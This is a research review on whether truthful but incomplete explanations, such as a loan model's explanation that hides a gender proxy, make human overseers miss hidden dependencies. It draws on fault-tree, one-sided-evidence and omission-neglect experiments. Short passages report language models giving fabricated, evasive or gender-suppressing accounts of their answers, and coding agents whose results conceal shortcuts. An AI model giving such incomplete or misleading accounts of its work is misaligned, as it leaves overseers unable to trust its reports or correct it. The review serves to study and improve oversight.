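# Do incomplete but valid explanations make human overseers less likely to notice hidden dependencies?

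## What the question asks and how an experiment could answer it

Many automated systems that recommend a decision also give a short explanation of why they recommended it. Banks use such systems to score loan applications, and hospitals use them to read scans. A person then looks at the recommendation and the explanation and decides whether to act. Psychologists and computer scientists have run many experiments on how explanations change that decision. Some of these experiments concern explanations that contain no false statements but leave out something the recommendation depends on.

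Suppose a bank's model rejects a woman's loan application. The loan officer's screen accurately shows how much each of three factors counted against her: the size of the loan, her income and her university. But the university is a women's college, and it lowers her score only because women in the bank's past records repaid late more often than men. Nobody tells the loan officer this. Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2023) studied this kind of case in a lending experiment, reported in *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*.

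The loan officer is an overseer, a person who must accept, reject or question an output before anyone uses it. The output may be a recommendation, a prediction, an answer or a judgment. An explanation is valid when every statement in it is true of the case and of the system that produced the output. It is incomplete when it leaves out at least one factor or premise the output depends on. The explanation on the loan officer's screen is valid but incomplete because it leaves out a hidden dependency, a factor that the output depends on and that the explanation does not reveal. Here, gender is hidden by a proxy feature, an input that stands in for another because the two are correlated. Postcodes can also stand in for race, and length of credit history for age.

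The rejection depends on gender even though the model never received gender as an input. The model gives weight to her college because, in the past records, the college predicted gender and gender was correlated with late repayment. Changing only the gender on her form would not affect her score, but replacing her college with a mixed one would raise it.

Standard technical checks on explanations can miss this. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) compares several of them. A sufficiency test keeps only the features that the explanation names and checks whether the model's score holds up. A comprehensiveness test removes those features and checks whether the score drops. If the bank's model has no inputs besides loan size, income and university, the explanation should pass both, because there is no gender input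 to keep or remove. Shanklin and colleagues also point out that a list of features can be read in more than one way: it can mean that the decision depended on these features, or that they were enough to produce it. An overseer who reads the list as ruling out any hidden influence would be wrong, even though the list is accurate.

A gap like this can also be lawful. When a US lender turns someone down, it must give the applicant its principal reasons, and the regulator, the CFPB, requires those reasons to "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The lender does not have to explain how or why a factor hurt the applicant. According to the law firm Husch Blackwell's summary, *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*, a rule effective July 21, 2026 also removed Regulation B's "effects test", under which a lender could be liable for a neutral-looking criterion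 that hurt one group more than others. That arguably leaves more of the work of spotting proxies to whoever reviews the model.

### How this differs from a false explanation

If the screen showed a missed payment that never happened, the loan officer could find the contradiction in the file. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of bad explanation that language models give for their own answers. A fabricated explanation gives a concrete but incorrect cause, and an evasive one gives no cause, as in "My selection reflects multiple factors and preferences." The bank's explanation is concrete and correct, so neither label fits it. Manipulated explanations, where someone alters the explaining tool to display harmless features instead of the ones the model used, also count as false. A valid explanation can be incomplete even when nobody tried to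 deceive.

With language models, it can be hard to tell an incomplete explanation from a false one. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026) includes a case where a model's report suppressed gender, which had driven the answer, and inflated factors that had not, so the report was false as well as incomplete. A chain of thought is the step-by-step reasoning a language model writes before or with its answer. Some researchers call it unfaithful whenever it omits a hint that changed the answer. Zaman and Srivastava (2025) reply in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that any readable account of the model's computation has to compress it, so a missing hint may only mean that the account is incomplete.

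An omission is signalled if the overseer can see that something is missing, as with a line reading "other factors, not shown". The omission of gender from the loan explanation is unsignalled, because nothing on the screen shows that a factor has been left out.

Loan scoring is an old use of statistics, but the question has become more pressing in 2026 because people now supervise AI agents, which take a goal, plan the steps and carry them out with software tools. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh report fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that tests coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex. They warn that an agent's finished result can conceal assumptions, shortcuts and improvised steps. Scientific papers already have a mild form of this problem. Researchers may write that they "removed outliers", which can hide a consequential choice about which measurements counted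 as errors. When an agent ends a long job with the same true but incomplete statement, its supervisor is in the loan officer's position. Passi and Singh add that very reliable agents can be harder to oversee than unreliable ones because their supervisors grow complacent.

### Accepting, detecting and asking

In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) divide an overseer's work into monitoring a system and intervening in it. This distinction matters when interpreting experiments, because a participant's final decision reveals little about what they noticed. One loan officer may spot the link between university and gender but still accept the rejection, because the loan is plainly too large for the income. Another may overturn the rejection because she distrusts the income figure, without thinking about gender. A researcher who counts only acceptances would wrongly conclude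 that the first officer missed the link and the second noticed it. In the experiment by Goyal and colleagues, participants whose explanations explicitly listed gender recognised the unfairness more often but still made less equal decisions.

Acceptance matters in its own right. The EU's data protection supervisor, the EDPS (2025), counts oversight as effective only when it has a tangible, positive effect on outcomes, and an overseer who notices a problem and does nothing has no such effect. But acceptance is not always a mistake, because overreliance means accepting a wrong output, and an output that rests on a hidden dependency can still be right.

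Asking for more information differs from both accepting and detecting. A loan officer who writes back to ask why the university matters has not detected anything yet and may not suspect that gender is involved, but asking is still probably the most useful thing she can do. According to Gaube and colleagues, monitoring succeeds only if the relevant cues are available and the overseer notices them and interprets them correctly. If an explanation leaves something out without signalling it, the cue may be missing however carefully the overseer reads. Some overseers will know that the university is a women's college, but the rest have to ask. An experiment with only accept and reject buttons cannot show whether they would ask.

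Studies have not consistently separated these outcomes. Lai, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making*, reviewed more than 100 papers and found that researchers lacked common frameworks and that their evaluation metrics were at an early stage. Five years later, Gaube and colleagues still describe human oversight as lacking a common foundation.

### Measuring detection

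An experiment needs to measure both the detection rate, which is the share of flawed or incomplete cases that overseers flag, and the false alarm rate, which is the share of sound cases they flag. The detection rate is nearly useless on its own because an overseer who flags everything scores 100%. In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) proposed analysing overseers with signal detection theory, a framework that psychologists developed for judgments made on noisy evidence.

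The theory starts from a simple picture. Every output gives the overseer some feeling of suspicion, which varies from case to case. Flawed outputs produce more suspicion on average than sound ones, but the two ranges overlap. The overseer sets a threshold and flags whatever exceeds it. Two things then determine the results: how far apart the two ranges lie, and where the overseer puts the threshold. The sensitivity measure d′ (pronounced "d-prime") estimates the distance alone:

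d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false alarm rate)

Here z is the inverse of the normal distribution. It turns a proportion into a number of standard deviations, so z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. A d′ of 0 means that overseers flag flawed and sound cases at the same rate.

In an invented example, overseers review 100 outputs, 20 of which have a hidden dependency. They flag 8 of those 20 and 12 of the other 80, so the detection rate is 0.40 and the false alarm rate is 0.15. Since z(0.40) is about −0.25 and z(0.15) is about −1.04, d′ is about 0.78. The overseers can tell the two kinds of output apart, though not well. Plain accuracy would be misleading here, because they judged 76 of the 100 outputs correctly (8 flags and 68 acceptances), while someone who never flagged anything would have judged 80 correctly.

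Now suppose that a warning makes the overseers more suspicious of everything, and they flag 13 of the 20 and 28 of the 80. The detection rate rises from 40% to 65%, but d′ is about 0.77, almost unchanged. The overseers have lowered their threshold for flagging without getting better at telling which outputs to suspect. Wixted (2026), in *Signal Detection Theory*, gives a similar example from memory research. One person recognises 84% of old faces and mistakes 16% of new ones for old, while another scores 98% and 50%, and both have a d′ of 2.0.

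The measure c gives the position of the threshold and equals minus the average of the two z values. In the invented case, c falls from about 0.64 to 0 after the warning. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, found a similar shift in a study of 290 people who judged whether a set of 16 words contained a given theme. Some worked alone. Others saw recommendations that the experimenters had prepared with GPT-4, by then an old model, and had set to be right 70% of the time. Neither d′ nor overall accuracy differed significantly between the groups, but the threshold did. Compared with people working alone, c was 0.19 lower with a bare recommendation and 0.34 lower with a recommendation plus an explanation and uncertainty cues. A "hit" in that study meant finding a theme, not catching an AI error, so the study does not measure oversight directly. It does show that changing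 the display can affect how readily people say yes while their ability to tell the cases apart stays about the same.

d′ makes demands on an experiment. Participants must see sound cases as well as flawed ones, and Wixted calls it a surprisingly common mistake to test only one kind. The formula also breaks down at rates of exactly 0 or 1, which turn up easily when each person judges only a few cases. Researchers then substitute a slightly less extreme value, such as 0.975 for someone who flags all 20 of 20. And the simple version assumes that suspicion varies equally among flawed and sound outputs, which real data often contradict.

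Langer and colleagues note that nobody can score how well people detect unfairness without first choosing a standard of fairness. Completeness also needs a standard. Every explanation leaves something out, so the experimenter has to decide beforehand which missing factors count.

### Three comparisons

Even with a good measure, the experiment needs a comparison. If people who read incomplete explanations score a d′ of 0.78, the explanations may have made them worse at the task, or people may score that well whatever they read.

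Comparison A tests an incomplete explanation against a no-explanation control, in which people see the same output without any explanation. If the control group flagged 12 of the 20 hidden dependencies, with the same 12 false alarms, their d′ would be about 1.29, and the explanation would have done harm. People in the control group cannot notice a gap in a text they never saw, so the experimenter has to ask everyone the same question about the output itself, such as whether it relies on something a lender should not use.

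A bad result in comparison A would not establish the cause, because any explanation, complete or not, might reassure people. Comparison B tests whether the omission itself has an effect by comparing an incomplete explanation with a complete one. The more informative outcomes here are whether people accept fewer outputs, or feel less sure, once they know about the missing factor. Detection is less informative because the complete explanation tells people what the factor is. If the two groups behave alike, the reason can be hard to determine. People may have ignored the explanation, worked out the missing factor unaided, or thought it unimportant.

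Comparison C tests omissions against visible errors. Suppose the loan officer's screen shows an income of $20,000 but the application form shows $40,000. A careful reader will catch the mismatch, whereas the missing link to gender doesn't contradict anything the officer can see. If overseers flag the wrong income far more often than the missing link, then omissions are harder to notice than errors. This conclusion holds only if the two flaws matter about equally, because an income error that would reverse the decision invites more scrutiny than an omission that would barely change it.

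Comparison A, with detection as the outcome, tests whether incomplete explanations make overseers less likely to notice a hidden dependency. B and C address the question less directly. In B, people can judge very differently once they know the missing factor, even if the incomplete explanation never made them less attentive. In C, omissions can be harder to notice than errors, even if people given no explanation miss the omitted factor just as often.

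Researchers could make all three comparisons in one experiment. They would randomly assign people to receive no explanation, an incomplete one or a complete one, and give them a mix of sound and flawed outputs, including some flawed outputs whose explanations contain a visible error. For each output, they would record whether the person accepted it, what the person flagged and why, and whether the person asked for anything more before deciding.

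## A fault diagram with branches removed: the 1978 car experiment

Psychologists studied incomplete lists of causes long before people had to review AI explanations. In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) used a problem familiar to drivers, a car that won't start.

A fault tree is a diagram of the ways a system can fail, with the possible causes grouped into branches. Engineers draw them for systems such as nuclear power plants, where serious accidents are too rare for engineers to estimate the risk by counting them. But the engineers may leave a cause out. At the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama, one fire damaged all five emergency core cooling systems because their control cables were too close together. A fault tree that treated the five systems as independent would have had no branch for that fire.

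*Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980), a later paper by the same three researchers, gives the details of the car experiment. College students saw one of three diagrams. The full tree had six named branches: battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, other engine problems, and mischief. One pruned tree lacked the starting, ignition and mischief branches, and the other lacked the battery, fuel and engine branches. All three diagrams ended with a branch called "All Other Problems", which the researchers told the students was there because the major categories "probably don't cover all possibilities". The students then imagined 100 trips delayed by a car that failed to start and estimated how many of the delays each branch caused.

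Taking a branch off a diagram doesn't change how often ignition systems break. A student who allowed for the missing branches would therefore have moved their failures to "other". These are the average answers:

| Cause | Full tree (93 students) | First pruned tree (29) | Second pruned tree (26) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26.4 | 43.2 | not shown |
| Starting system | 19.5 | not shown | 35.7 |
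| Fuel system | 19.3 | 30.9 | not shown |
| Ignition system | 14.4 | not shown | 34.3 |
| Engine | 7.6 | 11.6 | not shown |
| Mischief | 5.1 | not shown | 7.3 |
| All other problems | 7.8 | 14.0 | 22.7 |
| What "other" should have been | | 46.8 | 61.1 |

The full-tree group assigned 39.0 failures to the three branches missing from the first pruned tree. Only 6.2 of those, about 16%, moved to "other" when the branches were removed. With the second pruned tree, 14.9 of 53.3, or about 28%, moved to "other". In both cases, the rest went to the remaining branches.

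Even the 16% probably overstates how much the first group noticed. If those students had never thought about starters, ignition or mischief, and had divided the 100 failures among the four remaining lines in the same ratio as the full-tree group, they would have given 43.2 to the battery, 31.6 to fuel, 12.4 to the engine and 12.8 to "other". Their actual averages were 43.2, 30.9, 11.6 and 14.0. As a group, they answered almost exactly as if the missing causes did not exist. The second group did a little better, giving 22.7 to "other" where the same calculation predicts 16.7, perhaps because people readily think of a flat battery.

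### What the warning did and did not tell people

Students in this experiment knew that the list was probably incomplete, and they had a line for whatever was missing, but they still gave that line far too small a share. A loan officer whose screen ends with "other factors, not shown" is in a similar position, because she knows that factors are missing but has to guess how much they matter.

The signal was weak, though. Students with the full tree read the same sentence, so the others had no indication that half the named branches had been removed. The experiment therefore tests a routine disclaimer. It can't show how people would respond to a specific warning, such as "this diagram leaves out the electrical causes", or how much worse they would do with no warning.

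This is comparison B from the previous section, an incomplete account against a more complete one. No group worked without a diagram, and people without one may forget the ignition system too, so the results don't establish that a pruned tree is worse than no diagram. The students also had no output to accept or reject, and the researchers measured their estimates, which can't be used to calculate a detection rate or a false alarm rate.

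The figures of 46.8 and 61.1 are other students' estimates, not repair records, and another result from the same research suggests they are too high. When the researchers presented one set of problems as two branches instead of one, people blamed it for about 30% more failures. The full-tree group may therefore have overrated the starting and ignition systems because each had its own branch. But dividing 46.8 by 1.3 to correct for this still leaves 36, far above the 14.0 that students gave.

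The amount of detail under each branch mattered much less. Slovic and colleagues report that just mentioning a branch let people estimate how troublesome it would look when fully detailed. If that carries over to explanations of automated decisions, a short explanation that names every important factor could serve an overseer better than a long one that describes only half of them in detail.

A second study repeated the main finding and also asked how likely a car was to fail to start for any reason. People who saw a pruned tree thought failure less likely than people who saw the full one. This judgment is closer to what an overseer does, since someone who thinks a failure unlikely has less reason to look for one. Again, the comparison doesn't show whether the pruned tree reassured people or the full one alarmed them. Slovic and colleagues describe the second possibility when discussing nuclear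 waste, where an engineer who lists every improbable way that radioactivity could escape may leave the audience more worried than before.

### Mechanics

The researchers also gave the task to professional car mechanics with about 15 years of experience on average. Thirteen saw the full tree and 16 saw the first pruned tree. Based on the full-tree answers, "other" should have risen from 6.0 to 44.1 when the starting, ignition and mischief branches were removed. It rose to 21.5, so about 41% of the missing failures moved to "other".

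Slovic and colleagues concluded that the mechanics were "almost as insensitive as lay persons" to the deletions. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with the averages. On the same diagram, the students moved only 16%. The gap between the groups is wider when measured from what people would have written if they had ignored the missing branches and kept the other proportions the same. For the mechanics, that starting point is 9.7, and they moved about a third of the way from there to the correct answer, while the students moved about 4% of the way from theirs.

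The mechanics still left "other" at less than half its proper size, a poor result for people who repair ignition systems for a living. The groups were also very small. If three of the 16 had written 60 instead of 20, the average would have risen by 7.5. The data fit a large advantage for experts but could also fit a modest one.

Ofir (2000), in *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, found that people who knew more about the subject were more accurate and less biased than people who knew less, but they too failed to adjust fully for the missing branches.

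Strigini (1996), in *Engineering judgement in reliability and safety and its limits*, suggests why expertise would help only partly. An expert who judges a fault tree complete is probably comparing it with trees seen before and checking for the kinds of omission found in those. A mechanic who has often traced breakdowns to the ignition will look for that branch, but may not notice that a cause they have never met is missing. Strigini was surveying earlier research, including the car experiment, so this is an interpretation, not a separate test. If it is right, long experience with one lending model might not help a loan officer much in noticing the proxies in a new one.

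### Why "other" stayed too small

Researchers have disagreed about what causes this error, called pruning bias. One proposed cause is availability, the tendency to judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. People who read "ignition system" think of worn spark plugs and damp cables, but "all other problems" doesn't remind them of anything in particular.

Another possible explanation is that the categories are ambiguous. If the diagram has no branch for the starting system, a student who thinks of a corroded cable between the battery and the starter may count it under "battery". That student has remembered the cause but put it in a different category. Or people may trust whoever drew the diagram, reasoning that a competent author would have listed all the big causes and that whatever remains must be small. This would be a sensible inference in everyday life, and it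 would mean that people had considered the gap and dismissed it.

Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault Trees?*, tried to separate the three. They varied how credible the story behind the diagram was, and in separate tasks they observed which causes people thought of and how people sorted causes into branches. Availability was a broad problem, and ambiguity added to it wherever the categories or causes were unclear. Participants had definite ideas about what a credible fault tree looks like, but Russo and Kolzow could trace none of the underestimate to credibility.

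That last result is discouraging for oversight. Telling people to be more sceptical of the source might fix an error caused by misplaced trust, but if the missing cause never comes to mind, a sceptical reader can overlook it as easily as a trusting one.

Ofir's later experiments complicate the availability account, because people can judge by what they recall or by how hard it was to recall. In one experiment, people who listed more reasons for failure gave "other" a smaller share than those who listed fewer. They apparently took the difficulty of producing a long list as a sign that other problems were rare. Further experiments found this pattern in people who knew less about the subject, while those who knew more relied on the reasons they had recalled. Asking novice reviewers to add too many causes of their own could therefore make them less likely to suspect that others are missing.

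Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, suggest a different mechanism, in which people begin by giving every listed category an equal share and then adjust too little for what they know. Each category would start at about 14 failures out of 100 when seven are listed, and at 25 when four are. The three removed branches and "other" would therefore start at a combined 57 on the full tree, while on the pruned tree "other" would have to cover all of them starting from 25. This also explains why splitting a branch in two makes it seem more important, since it then gets two shares. In five studies, Fox and Clemen found that judgments leaned towards equal shares, though less so among people who knew the subject, and that even leading experts in decision analysis were susceptible. They argue that availability, ambiguity and participants' guesses about what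 the experimenter wants cannot fully account for the pattern.

Equal shares can't fully explain the car experiment either. Someone who starts "other" at 25 and adjusts too little towards 46.8, or even towards 36, should end up above 25. The students who saw the first pruned tree wrote 14.0 on average, those who saw the second 22.7, and the mechanics 21.5. Availability is the most plausible explanation for why all three averages were below 25. The two mechanisms may well operate together.

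Ding and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, retested the equal-shares idea with 603 Americans, using questions from a 2003 study rather than fault trees. Asking whether Sunday will be hotter than every other day next week suggests two possibilities, while asking whether the hottest day next week will be Sunday suggests seven. The 2003 study had found that people give higher probabilities when the wording suggests two. Ding and Feldman mostly reproduced such effects on probability estimates, but they were weaker. They found no consistent support for the one study in which people made a choice, where 23% had originally taken a risky option under the two-way wording and 11% under the other. Underestimating what is missing may therefore not always change an overseer's decision to accept or reject.

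## Half the arguments, the same confidence: experiments on one-sided information

After the car experiment, psychologists and economists studied people who had to make a recommendation, a prediction or a product judgment from only part of the relevant information. The participants read about a school, a lawsuit, a row of numbers or a bicycle, and the researchers controlled what was left out. None of these experiments tested an explanation of an AI output.

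Gehlbach, Robinson and Fletcher (2024), in *The illusion of information adequacy*, had 1,261 people in the United States read an online article about a school whose water supply was drying up. The school could merge with another one, or stay separate and hope for rain. The control group of 252 read seven pieces of information: three benefits of merging, three benefits of staying separate and one neutral point. Everyone else read the neutral point and only one side's three arguments. Nothing in the article indicated that the other side's arguments were missing.

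All participants then recommended a decision. In the control group, 55% chose the merger. That share was 33 percentage points higher among people who read only the arguments for merging, and 32 points lower among those who read only the arguments for staying separate.

Readers who saw only one side's arguments rated their information about as highly as the control group did. Half of them, along with the control group, rated what they had read on five points, including whether there was enough of it and whether it was relevant and trustworthy. The average rating was 0.69 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the estimated effect of having only half the information was 0.00 (95% confidence interval −0.021 to 0.022). Gehlbach and colleagues call this the illusion of information adequacy. Their scale combines quantity with other qualities, so a reader who trusted all four items but wanted more of them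 could still have given a high score. But when asked separately whether they understood enough of the key details to make a good decision, people in every group again gave about the same average rating, roughly two-thirds of the way up the scale.

One-sided readers were also more confident that their recommendation was the best one (0.71 against 0.65).

Two other measures come closest to showing whether half an account stops people asking for the rest. The first was how far people still had questions about important details. Every group averaged near the middle of the scale, so people still had some questions. But those who had read four items, with three arguments removed, had about as many as those who had read all seven. The answers don't show what the questions were about, so someone wondering about bus routes would count the same as someone wondering about the case against merging.

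Gehlbach and colleagues also asked participants how curious they would be to read a second article. The average was fairly high, at 0.70, but it is reported only for all the groups together, so it can't show whether the one-sided readers were less curious. Curiosity was almost unrelated to confidence, with a correlation of 0.02. If feeling sure of an incomplete account made people less curious, the more confident participants should have been less curious, and they weren't. But participants only had to say how curious they were, while an overseer with a queue of cases has to spend time on every question.

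The remaining one-sided readers got a second article containing the arguments they had missed. The researchers predicted that these people would stick to their first recommendation. About two-thirds did, but enough switched that 52% ended up recommending the merger, close to the control group's 55%. These readers' confidence fell from 0.71 to 0.67. Gehlbach and colleagues suspect that people changed their minds easily because few had strong prior views about a fictional school. An overseer with no stake in the output might be equally willing to reconsider, but only if she learns about the missing factor.

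### Is it a mistake to assume that nothing is missing?

Readers who saw only one side had no particular reason to be suspicious. Nobody can search every article for arguments it leaves out, so it's usually sensible to treat an account that seems complete as complete. Gehlbach and colleagues anticipate this objection and reply that people outside the laboratory often can't tell what they haven't been told either. This defends the experiment's realism well, but it doesn't show that the readers reasoned badly.

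If an overseer approves a bad output because nothing signalled an omission, the damage is the same whether or not her mistake was reasonable, but the remedy may differ. If people overlook gaps only because nothing points to them, signalling the gaps should be enough.

Brenner, Koehler and Tversky (1996), in *On the Evaluation of One-sided Evidence*, had already tested people who knew they were hearing only one side. Students read about six legal disputes. In one, a union representative sued a drugstore for false arrest after its manager, who wanted him to meet employees in a back room, had him handcuffed for trespassing. The students predicted how many of 20 jurors, who had read both sides' arguments and voted separately, had sided with the plaintiff. Most of the students read only one side's arguments, and the researchers told them so repeatedly, in writing and aloud. Neither side's arguments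 contained new facts, and a reader could largely have guessed the arguments from the background.

Students who read only the plaintiff's side predicted an average of 12.3 votes for the plaintiff, those who read only the defendant's side predicted 9.5, and those who read both predicted 11.3. When actors delivered longer arguments on video, the gap between the one-sided groups widened. People who saw only the plaintiff's side predicted an average of 12.6 votes, those who saw only the defendant's side predicted 7.7, and those who saw both predicted 9.9.

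The students also gave a range that they were 90% sure contained the true number of votes. Those who had heard one side gave slightly narrower ranges than those who had heard both (10.4 votes against 11.1 in the written version, and 7.9 against 8.6 on video), even though they had an extra source of uncertainty and should have given wider ones. Brenner and colleagues attribute this to the consistency of one-sided arguments, because people feel surer of a prediction when the evidence doesn't conflict.

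If that is right, the extra confidence may not carry over to every incomplete explanation. The bank's hidden use of gender counts against the loan applicant, as the three listed factors do, so disclosing it would not add an argument for the other side. It would give the loan officer a reason to distrust the recommendation, and nothing in the school article or the lawsuits did that.

The written version also included a rough no-explanation control, because the one-sided readers saw only the background facts in two of the six cases. Their predictions in those cases missed the true share of votes by 0.21 on average, compared with 0.22 when they read the plaintiff's arguments and 0.18 when they read the defendant's. One-sided arguments pulled the predictions towards one party but did not make them clearly less accurate. The comparison is loose, since the cases without arguments always came first.

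Most of the students seem to have understood that seeing only one side should lower their confidence. In a later experiment, Brenner and colleagues asked some of them whether seeing both sides would have made them more or less confident, and 60% said more. These students had first rated the likely strength of the missing arguments, and on average they expected them to be only slightly weaker than the ones they had read. Making that rating before predicting cut the gap between the predictions of the plaintiff's and the defendant's readers from 7.1 votes to 2.7. The bias therefore came mostly from failing to think about the other side, and much less from a low opinion of it.

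Some of the gap may have been justified, because a surprisingly strong argument is evidence about how jurors will vote. Nobody can calculate exactly how far it should have moved a prediction.

### When people know what is being hidden

*What You See Is All There Is* (Enke, 2020) used a task with a calculable right answer. A computer drew six numbers at random from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150, and participants earned money for estimating their average accurately. Each participant saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The computer then showed the numbers on the same side of 100 as the guess, adding others only if there were fewer than three, and withheld the rest. Participants had to answer questions about this rule correctly before they could start.

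In one round, people who began with a 150 and guessed high went on to see 110, 150 and 110. Two numbers were missing. Both had to be below 100, which made them 70 on average, so the best estimate was

(150 + 110 + 150 + 110 + 70 + 70) / 6 = 110.

Someone who forgot about the missing numbers would average the four visible ones and answer 130. The median answer was 120. In a comparison group, whose screens showed a 70 in place of each hidden number, the median was 110.

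Across all rounds, Enke scored answers on a scale from 0, for allowing fully for the hidden numbers, to 1, for ignoring them. Hiding the numbers raised the score by 0.4 to 0.6. About half the participants answered consistently enough for Enke to identify a strategy, and 87% of those either allowed fully for the hidden numbers or ignored them entirely. Telling overseers that an explanation leaves something out may likewise help some of them a lot and others not at all, and an average would hide that difference.

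The math was not the main obstacle, since almost 80% of participants answered correctly when Enke asked directly for the average of ten numbers that were all above 100 or all below it. Feedback on earlier rounds didn't help, but a one-line hint to pay attention to the numbers not shown cut the average score from 0.50 to 0.30. The most likely explanation is that participants never thought of the hidden numbers. Russo and Kolzow reached the same conclusion about missing branches on a fault tree.

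People neglected hidden information more when the visible information was complicated. Enke compared screens showing numbers such as 150, 104, 148 and 114 with screens showing 130 four times. The hidden numbers were all 70 in both versions, so they were equally easy to account for. But people who saw the varied numbers had neglect scores 0.25 to 0.29 higher, even though they spent longer on the task. An overseer working hard to follow a dense explanation may have less attention left for what it omits.

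The experiments by Brenner and colleagues and by Enke are both evidence against the objection that people overlook gaps only when nothing signals them. Enke's evidence is stronger because participants knew how many numbers were missing and whether they were above or below 100, and because their estimates could be compared with a correct one. Overseers rarely know that much about what an explanation leaves out.

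### What makes people notice a gap

Consumer researchers use the term "omission neglect" for the failure to allow for missing information. *Overestimating the Importance of the Given Information in Multiattribute Consumer Judgment* (Sanbonmatsu, Kardes and colleagues, 2003) describes an earlier experiment on this. People with little or moderate knowledge of cameras liked a camera just as much, and felt just as sure of their opinion, whether they read a short or a long list of its good points. They became more cautious only when the researchers made them aware that something important was missing.

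An incomplete description can also change people's idea of what a complete one would contain. Sanbonmatsu and colleagues gave each of 171 students one of two sets of four comments about a bicycle. One set covered features such as frame strength and riding comfort, and the other covered features such as weight and warranty. The researchers then removed the comments and asked which features matter most in judging a bicycle. On average, students named 2.25 of the four features they had read about and 1.23 of the four in the other set. This effect would make gaps harder to spot, because readers would be checking the description against a standard partly taken from it.

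The students may have been right to infer that the features they read about were important. People normally expect a speaker to mention what matters most, so a comment about the frame is some evidence that frames are important. Sanbonmatsu and colleagues reply that students who knew a lot about bicycles showed no significant preference for the features they had read about (2.22 against 1.78). But there were only 18 of these students, and people who already know what matters in a bicycle have little need to infer it from a description. The legal and number experiments are better at excluding this inference, since participants knew that random assignment or a fixed rule determined what they saw. A loan officer has stronger grounds for the inference than any of these students, because the law requires US lenders to give their principal reasons.

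Comparison helped non-experts. In the second experiment, students who read about a single car with three good features rated it 1.29 on a scale from −4 to 4. Those who also read about a second car, described by six different features, rated the first 0.66. The second description probably reminded them of what the first left out, though a car with more good points may also have made the first look worse. An explanation of another loan decision could remind overseers of missing factors only if it mentioned different ones, so a system that always reports loan size, income and university would never do this.

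In the third experiment, 98 business students read about three features of a car, then divided 100 points of importance between a list of features and "all other attributes". Students whose list contained only those three features gave them 80.8 points, while students with a list of nine gave the same three 34.7. The short list thus produced the same kind of error as a pruned fault tree. Students with the longer list also liked the car less and rated the information about it as less sufficient (3.12 against 3.90, on a scale from 0 to 9). But the researchers had shown them the missing items, so they hadn't discovered the gap themselves.

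Later studies looked at mindset and mood. Pfeiffer, Deval and colleagues (2014), in *Effects of Construal Level on Omission Detection and Multiattribute Evaluation*, found that people were more sensitive to missing information when they thought about a product in concrete rather than abstract terms. *The influence of positive affect on sensitivity to important omissions* (2022) reports that people in a good mood were less keen to buy a product described incompletely and, in two of its four experiments, wanted more information about it. Wanting more information is closer to asking a question than what most of these studies measure, but the samples were small, with 39 students in the first experiment.

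Expertise, comparison and a full list of criteria probably work by giving people an idea of what a complete description would include. An experienced loan officer would probably wonder why an explanation didn't mention credit history. But gender is not on any lender's list of proper criteria, so an explanation that omits it would look normal to her.

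## What people read into truthful explanations of simple models

In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues (2025) tested whether readers notice what an explanation of a machine-learning model leaves out. They showed explanations of medical predictions to 200 adults in the United Kingdom, 79% of whom said they knew nothing or almost nothing about machine learning.

The models predicted whether a patient had a high or low risk of a chronic disease from measurements such as glucose, blood pressure and body mass index (BMI). About half the participants saw explanations of a logistic regression, which multiplies each measurement by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. The others saw explanations of a decision tree, which sorts patients with a series of questions, such as whether their glucose is above a set level. The researchers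 chose these simple methods because they could check every explanation against the model itself. Explanations of more complex models are often approximations, so a reader's mistake might come from a false statement rather than an omission.

Each participant saw four kinds of explanation, each for a different patient and disease:

- Feature importance was a bar chart of how heavily the model relied on each measurement across all patients. Glucose might have the longest bar.
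- A decision surface was a map for one patient, with glucose on one axis and BMI on the other, for example. It showed which combinations would give a high-risk result if the patient's other measurements stayed the same.
- A counterfactual was a sentence giving the smallest change that would have altered the result. It might tell a high-risk patient that a glucose of 150 and a BMI of 30 would have meant low risk.
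- Model architecture was the model itself, either as a formula with a table of weights or as a tree diagram.

For each explanation, participants judged two statements as "true", "false" or "cannot infer from the explanation". The explanation contained the answer to only one of them. An answerable statement for the bar chart was that the model used all seven measurements and relied most on glucose. An unanswerable one was that increasing a person's BMI and insulin would increase their predicted risk. The bars show how much each measurement matters but not whether it raises or lowers the predicted risk, so the right answer was "cannot infer".

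| Explanation | Correct on answerable statements | Correct on unanswerable statements |
|---|---|---|
| Decision surface | 85% | about 24% |
| Feature importance | 68% | about 20% |
| Counterfactual | 53% | 39% |
| Model architecture | 50% | about 27% |

The paper shows three of the figures for unanswerable statements only on a graph, so the approximate values in the table come from its regression coefficients. Accuracy on unanswerable statements was higher than the one third expected from random guessing among the three answers only for the counterfactual.

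### Reluctance to answer "cannot infer"

Scores below a third could mean that people avoid "cannot infer" in any quiz. It can feel like giving up, and few people expect half the questions to have no answer. Participants did choose it only 1.875 times on average, though it was the right answer to four of the eight questions.

Signal detection theory can separate this reluctance from an inability to see the gaps, if each "cannot infer" answer counts as a flag. The percentages in the table's last column add up to about 1.1 correct flags per person on the four unanswerable statements, a detection rate of 28%. The other 0.77 flags per person must have gone to the four answerable statements, a false alarm rate of 19%. Sensitivity (d′) is therefore about 0.3, and response bias (c) is about 0.73. The high c confirms that people were reluctant to answer "cannot infer", and the low d′ means they could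 barely tell which statements the explanation left open. The calculation is rough because it pools 200 people and four kinds of explanation.

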